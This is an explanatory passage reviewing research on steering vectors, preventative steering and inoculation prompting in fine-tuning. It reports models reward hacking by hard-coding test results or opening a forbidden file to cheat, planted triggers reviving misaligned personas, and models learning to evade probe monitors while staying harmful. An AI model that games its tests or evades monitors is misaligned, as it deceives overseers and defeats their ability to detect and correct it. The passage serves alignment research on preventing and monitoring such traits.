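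The tasks also differed. The medical models had to refuse a whole subject, while the Olmo models had to continue a sentence about a minority group without insulting anyone, which requires telling toxic text from acceptable text on the same subject. The neurology probe suggests that token filtering would make such distinctions harder in medicine too. Neither team ran the experiment that would separate these explanations, which is to remove toxic tokens and then train the model to refuse all toxic prompts, or to remove medical tokens and then train it to refuse only the dangerous medical questions. One obstacle to such work, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), is that pretraining experiments are expensive and slow to give results.

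The difference in tasks is probably the most important of these factors, because it explains the results within the medical experiment as well as the difference between the two experiments. Removing tokens about a subject is likely to make later refusal training easier if the model should never discuss that subject. For behaviour that depends on judgement, some exposure to harmful text seems to help, and labelled or carefully rewritten examples are a safer way to provide it than unedited abusive text.

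Training on raw abuse has a further drawback when others hold the weights, because they can switch off steering. Without steering, the 4chan model has an RTP score of 46.1, compared with 31.2 for the clean model. DPO at least puts the correction in the weights, but the team did not test how much further training would undo it.

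## Is a steering vector better used in training or at generation?

Steering at generation works only while whoever hosts the model keeps applying the vector. A developer can instead apply the vector during fine-tuning and then discard it, leaving only its effect on the weights. In that case, the developer usually steers towards the unwanted trait rather than away from it.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as malice, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Persona Matters* (2026) applies their method to seven traits. For each trait, the researchers wrote five instructions that encourage it and five that encourage its opposite, and had the model answer 20 questions under both kinds of instruction. A second model scored the answers, and the researchers discarded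 any that were incoherent or didn't show the intended behaviour. The persona vector at each layer is the difference between the average activations for the two groups of remaining answers.

A developer can use such a vector before, during or after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the developer can use it to flag data that would shift the trait, by measuring how far the model's average activations extend along the vector on a training answer and on the answer the model would have written itself. Suppose the vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the average activations are (5, 10) on the training answer and (5, 5) on the model's own. The measurements are 11 and 7, and the difference of 4 suggests that training on this answer would push the model towards the trait.

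The host can subtract the vector from the fine-tuned model's activations at generation, which is ordinary activation steering. The developer can instead add the vector to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it once training ends, a method Chen and colleagues call preventative steering.

### Why adding a trait can keep it out of the weights

Training changes the weights only where the model's predictions differ from the data. If the vector already makes the model sycophantic, its predictions mostly match sycophantic training answers, so training does little to push the weights toward sycophancy.

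Suppose a model flatters the user in 10 percent of its answers, and a developer wants to teach it medicine from answers that flatter half the time. Ordinary training would raise the log-odds of flattery from −2.2 to 0. If a steering vector adds 2.2 to the log-odds during training, the steered model already flatters half the time, so the gradients that would raise or lower flattery cancel out on average. The medical content is still unfamiliar, so the model learns it as usual. Removing the vector afterwards returns flattery to 10 percent.

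Training with a stronger vector makes the model flatter users less than it did originally. If the vector adds 3 to the log-odds, training lowers the model's own log-odds to −3, and flattery falls to 4.7 percent once the vector is removed. Flattery also falls below its original level if the training answers flatter no more than the model does. In that case, training with a vector that adds 2.2 lowers flattery to 1.2 percent. Real vectors are less predictable because their effect varies with context.

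### Learning facts without inventing them

In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) compared the two uses when teaching a model true facts from after its training cutoff. The model can't easily distinguish these facts from invented ones, so training on them may also teach it to make up facts.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 recent facts, each rephrased as 20 short conversations, and used the hallucination vector in all layers. For each method, they then found the steering strength that returned hallucination to its level before fine-tuning.

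| Model | Accuracy on the new facts (%) |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6 |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 93 |
| Fine-tuned, vector subtracted at generation | 37 |
| Vector added during fine-tuning | 79 |

Subtracting the vector at generation also substantially lowered scores on MMLU's exam questions, while preventative steering preserved them. The comparison is fair because both methods were tested with the same training data and reached the same level of hallucination. But it covers only one model and one trait, and subtracting a hallucination vector may be especially damaging when the task is to recall newly learned facts.

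Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on medical data that don't encourage bad traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from modest starting levels to about zero, as expected from the arithmetic above, and MMLU accuracy barely changed.

### What happened to refusal

Steering can weaken refusals without lowering exam scores, so Tang, Murillo and colleagues (*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, 2026) added three tests of how models respond to harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that elicit sycophancy or hallucination and varied the steering strength from 0 to 3. MMLU accuracy moved by at most 2.1 points in any series, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly.

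Refusal changed much more. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, without steering and at strength 3. The last column shows how strongly the trait remained at strength 3, also in percent, compared with 89 to 100 percent without steering.

| Vector | Model | Attacks, no steering | Attacks, strength 3 | Trait, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
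| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 7B | 20 | 14 | 59.8 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 48 | 76.4 |

The hallucination vector changed refusal more than it changed hallucination. Most of the improvement in refusal came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96 percent. Tang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened refusal, and that steering largely prevented this. A plausible reason is that inventing a fact and complying with a harmful request both require answering when the model would otherwise have declined, so one vector may affect both.

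The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, compliance with unsafe prompts from XSTest rose from 42 to 59 percent, while the harm score on the StrongREJECT benchmark fell from 67 to 61. In Llama, HarmBench attacks succeeded more often, but XSTest compliance fell. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that steering made the model safer or less safe, depending on the test. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

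The traits remained much stronger in Tang and colleagues' experiment than in Chen and Arditi's. One likely reason is that Tang and colleagues steered only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them. Tang and colleagues also trained on answers chosen to show the trait, while Chen and Arditi trained on true facts.

Tang and colleagues subtracted the vector at generation, which reduced trait expression to below 6 percent in every model. Coherence stayed above 89 percent, except when they steered Llama against hallucination, where it fell to 40 percent. But the original models they steered expressed the traits at only 4 to 34 percent, whereas preventative steering had to counter training data that pushed the traits to 89 percent or more. The final percentages therefore don't show which method is stronger, because lowering a trait from 34 to 6 percent is a different task from keeping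 it at 60 percent when it would have reached 95.

A calibrated test would subtract the vector from the fine-tuned model and compare the methods at equal trait expression. The audit also didn't measure refusal when the vector was subtracted at generation. It is therefore good evidence that preventative steering has side effects, but it doesn't show whether they are larger or smaller than those of steering at generation.

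### Getting the same effect from a prompt

A developer can also make the model express the unwanted trait during training by asking for it. Two teams published this method, called inoculation prompting, at the same time in 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers, each written in both Spanish and capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English, often in capitals.

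The calculation resembles the one for preventative steering. Let p be the probability of a training answer under an ordinary prompt, p′ its probability under the inoculation prompt, and q its frequency in the training data. The change that training has to produce splits into two parts:

log(q/p) = log(p′/p) + log(q/p′)

The prompt supplies the first part of the change, and the weights have to learn the second. If p is 0.0001, p′ is 0.01 and q is 0.02, the whole change is 5.3 nats, and the prompt supplies 4.6 of them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this "explaining away" the unwanted behaviour.

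The prompt helps only if the model already connects it with the behaviour. Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a prompt that named the language. A similar prompt for an assistant called Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.

Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to greatly reduce emergent misalignment from three narrow datasets, including insecure code. The models still learned the narrow tasks. Another prompt disabled a planted trigger by mentioning only "an unusual token", so a developer wouldn't need to know the trigger.

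In a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of flawed data. In one, every answer to a coding problem passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected result. With two of four inoculation prompts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on such answers still wrote correct programs more often than before training.

The prompt's wording mattered a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt that most strongly produces the bad behaviour before training. In four cases, the correlation between how strongly a prompt did this and its later success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, this selection method failed because the base model didn't follow the instructions.

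Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production reinforcement learning, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by MacDiarmid and colleagues that the method cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 percent in such training.

### When the behaviour comes back

The model still learns whatever the prompt doesn't supply, and it learns this with the prompt present, so similar wording can bring the behaviour back later. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of tests that used the same answer format as those 90 examples. They also trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and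 seven gave that name at most 1 percent of the time.

When the researchers repeated the training instruction in the test, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. Results varied widely between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, only close variants of that prompt had this effect.

Similar triggers may exist in models that passed earlier tests. Models trained on insecure code seemed well behaved in those tests if the user in the training data had requested the code for teaching. But when Dubiński and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 models trained this way unrelated questions presented as class material, the models gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time.

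In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it wrote itself, which may help. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately false answers, it later gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time under the exact inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6 percent when another model had written the training answers. Looser variants of the prompt no longer had any effect. But training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B.

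Inoculation can also fail. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a study by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. *How Hard Is It to Inoculate Against Misalignment?* found no simple prompt that cleanly reduced misalignment from a set of realistic reward hacks. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of six models more willing to follow requests for bad behaviour. The method can also weaken traits the developer wants, because a fixed training prompt can make those traits depend on the prompt too. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), Dymkiewicz and colleagues address this by leaving the inoculation prompt off some clean examples.

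Riché and colleagues compared inoculation prompting with preventative steering. Averaged over nine experiments, neither method beat the other at both suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. Steering did better where a prompt couldn't produce the trait. Three such experiments involved an unfamiliar cipher, hate speech that the model refused to write, and a base model that followed instructions poorly. Preventative steering succeeded in two of them, and inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods.

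The paper's proposed method did well in all three. It trains a small set of added weights to produce the bad trait, attaches them during fine-tuning and removes them afterwards. The basic version left fewer and weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompting, but the uncertainty was too large to say how much better the method is overall. For a trait that a prompt easily produces, a developer may reasonably start with inoculation prompting, which needs no access to activations, and then test the model with prompts that resemble the one used in training.

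### Steering to find better answers

Steering during reinforcement learning can also help a model learn from problems it rarely solves. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing from the group. A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has a 15 percent chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If steering raised the success rate to 10 percent for two of the eight attempts, that chance would rise to 28 percent.

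Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*. They subtract the activations of wrong answers from those of right answers to the same problem, sort the differences into three clusters and average each cluster to get a vector. For each new problem, the model writes two answers with each vector and two without any. They update the vectors during training and remove them afterwards.

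The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, in percent.

| Training | No steering at generation | Steering at generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.74 | 18.86 |
| GRPO | 25.47 | 25.81 |
| GRPO with steered exploration | 30.34 | 30.85 |

Steering a fixed model raised accuracy by at most about half a percentage point, whereas steering during training raised it by nearly five. The gain over GRPO was smaller in an 8-billion-parameter model, where accuracy rose from 48.96 to 50.83 percent. Part of the benefit came from making the answers more varied. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the averaged differences with random vectors, they still got almost half of the improvement, with an accuracy of 27.76 percent.

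In preventative steering, by contrast, the model doesn't learn what the vector supplies, because the vector stays in place while the program calculates the weight update. The update therefore covers only what the vector doesn't already supply. Zeng and colleagues use the vector to write the answers but calculate the update for the unsteered model, which therefore has to learn to write such answers without the vector. *VSPO* (2026) describes another method that steers during GRPO to make a change in behaviour last.

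### Does the vector still measure the trait?

A developer may want to keep using a vector as a monitor that raises an alarm when the activations extend too far along it. Training can make this monitor unreliable, because it can lower the reading either by stopping the behaviour or by changing how the model represents it.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues tested both possibilities with linear probes. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on an arithmetic game in which it could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Under ordinary GRPO, the model was cheating in every attempt within ten updates. When they lowered the reward each time a probe detected cheating, the model almost never cheated and solved 96 to 98 percent of the problems honestly.

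The probe's accuracy after training depended on how training used it. When gradients passed through the probe, training could directly alter the activations it read, and its accuracy at recognising cheating fell from 98 to 57 percent (chance is 50 percent). When the probe's score affected only the reward, accuracy stayed at 87 to 90 percent. A new probe fitted to the trained model's activations reached 97 to 98 percent in every case.

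Fel and colleagues found the same pattern for harmful answers. They measured the chance that a probe ranks a harmful answer above a harmless one. When gradients passed through the probe, that chance fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. In one longer run it fell to 0.30, which is worse than guessing. New probes recovered nearly all of the drop.

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, had reached a more optimistic conclusion. Models quickly learned to evade a fixed probe while remaining harmful. Refitting the probe after every update prevented this and made the models less harmful, and a fresh probe could still detect the trait afterwards. But when Fel and colleagues repeated this kind of training, a probe fitted before training no longer worked afterwards, whether or not the probe used in training had been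 refitted. The trait can therefore still be measured after training, but doing so may require a new probe.

The training algorithm also affects whether probes keep working. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, found that probes remained usable after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but that models partly evaded them after supervised fine-tuning. Retraining the probes restored high accuracy.

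Persona vectors pose a further problem because they are differences between averages, not trained probes. In one of Fel and colleagues' models, the difference between harmful and harmless answers rotated by about 50 degrees during training, yet the original probe still worked. The cosine of 50 degrees is 0.64, so the old vector would push only 64 percent as far along the new direction as along the old one. A probe can therefore keep working after training even when the matching steering vector points well away from the new direction.

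None of these experiments tested a persona vector after preventative steering. Preventative steering doesn't train the model to lower a monitor's reading, but the later layers might still learn to respond less to the vector, which would change what the reading means. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether a map of persona vectors still holds after fine-tuning. A developer can check a vector after training by extracting it again and testing the old and new versions on answers already labelled for the trait. This requires examples of the trait from the trained model, which may be hard to obtain if the trait appears only after an unknown trigger.
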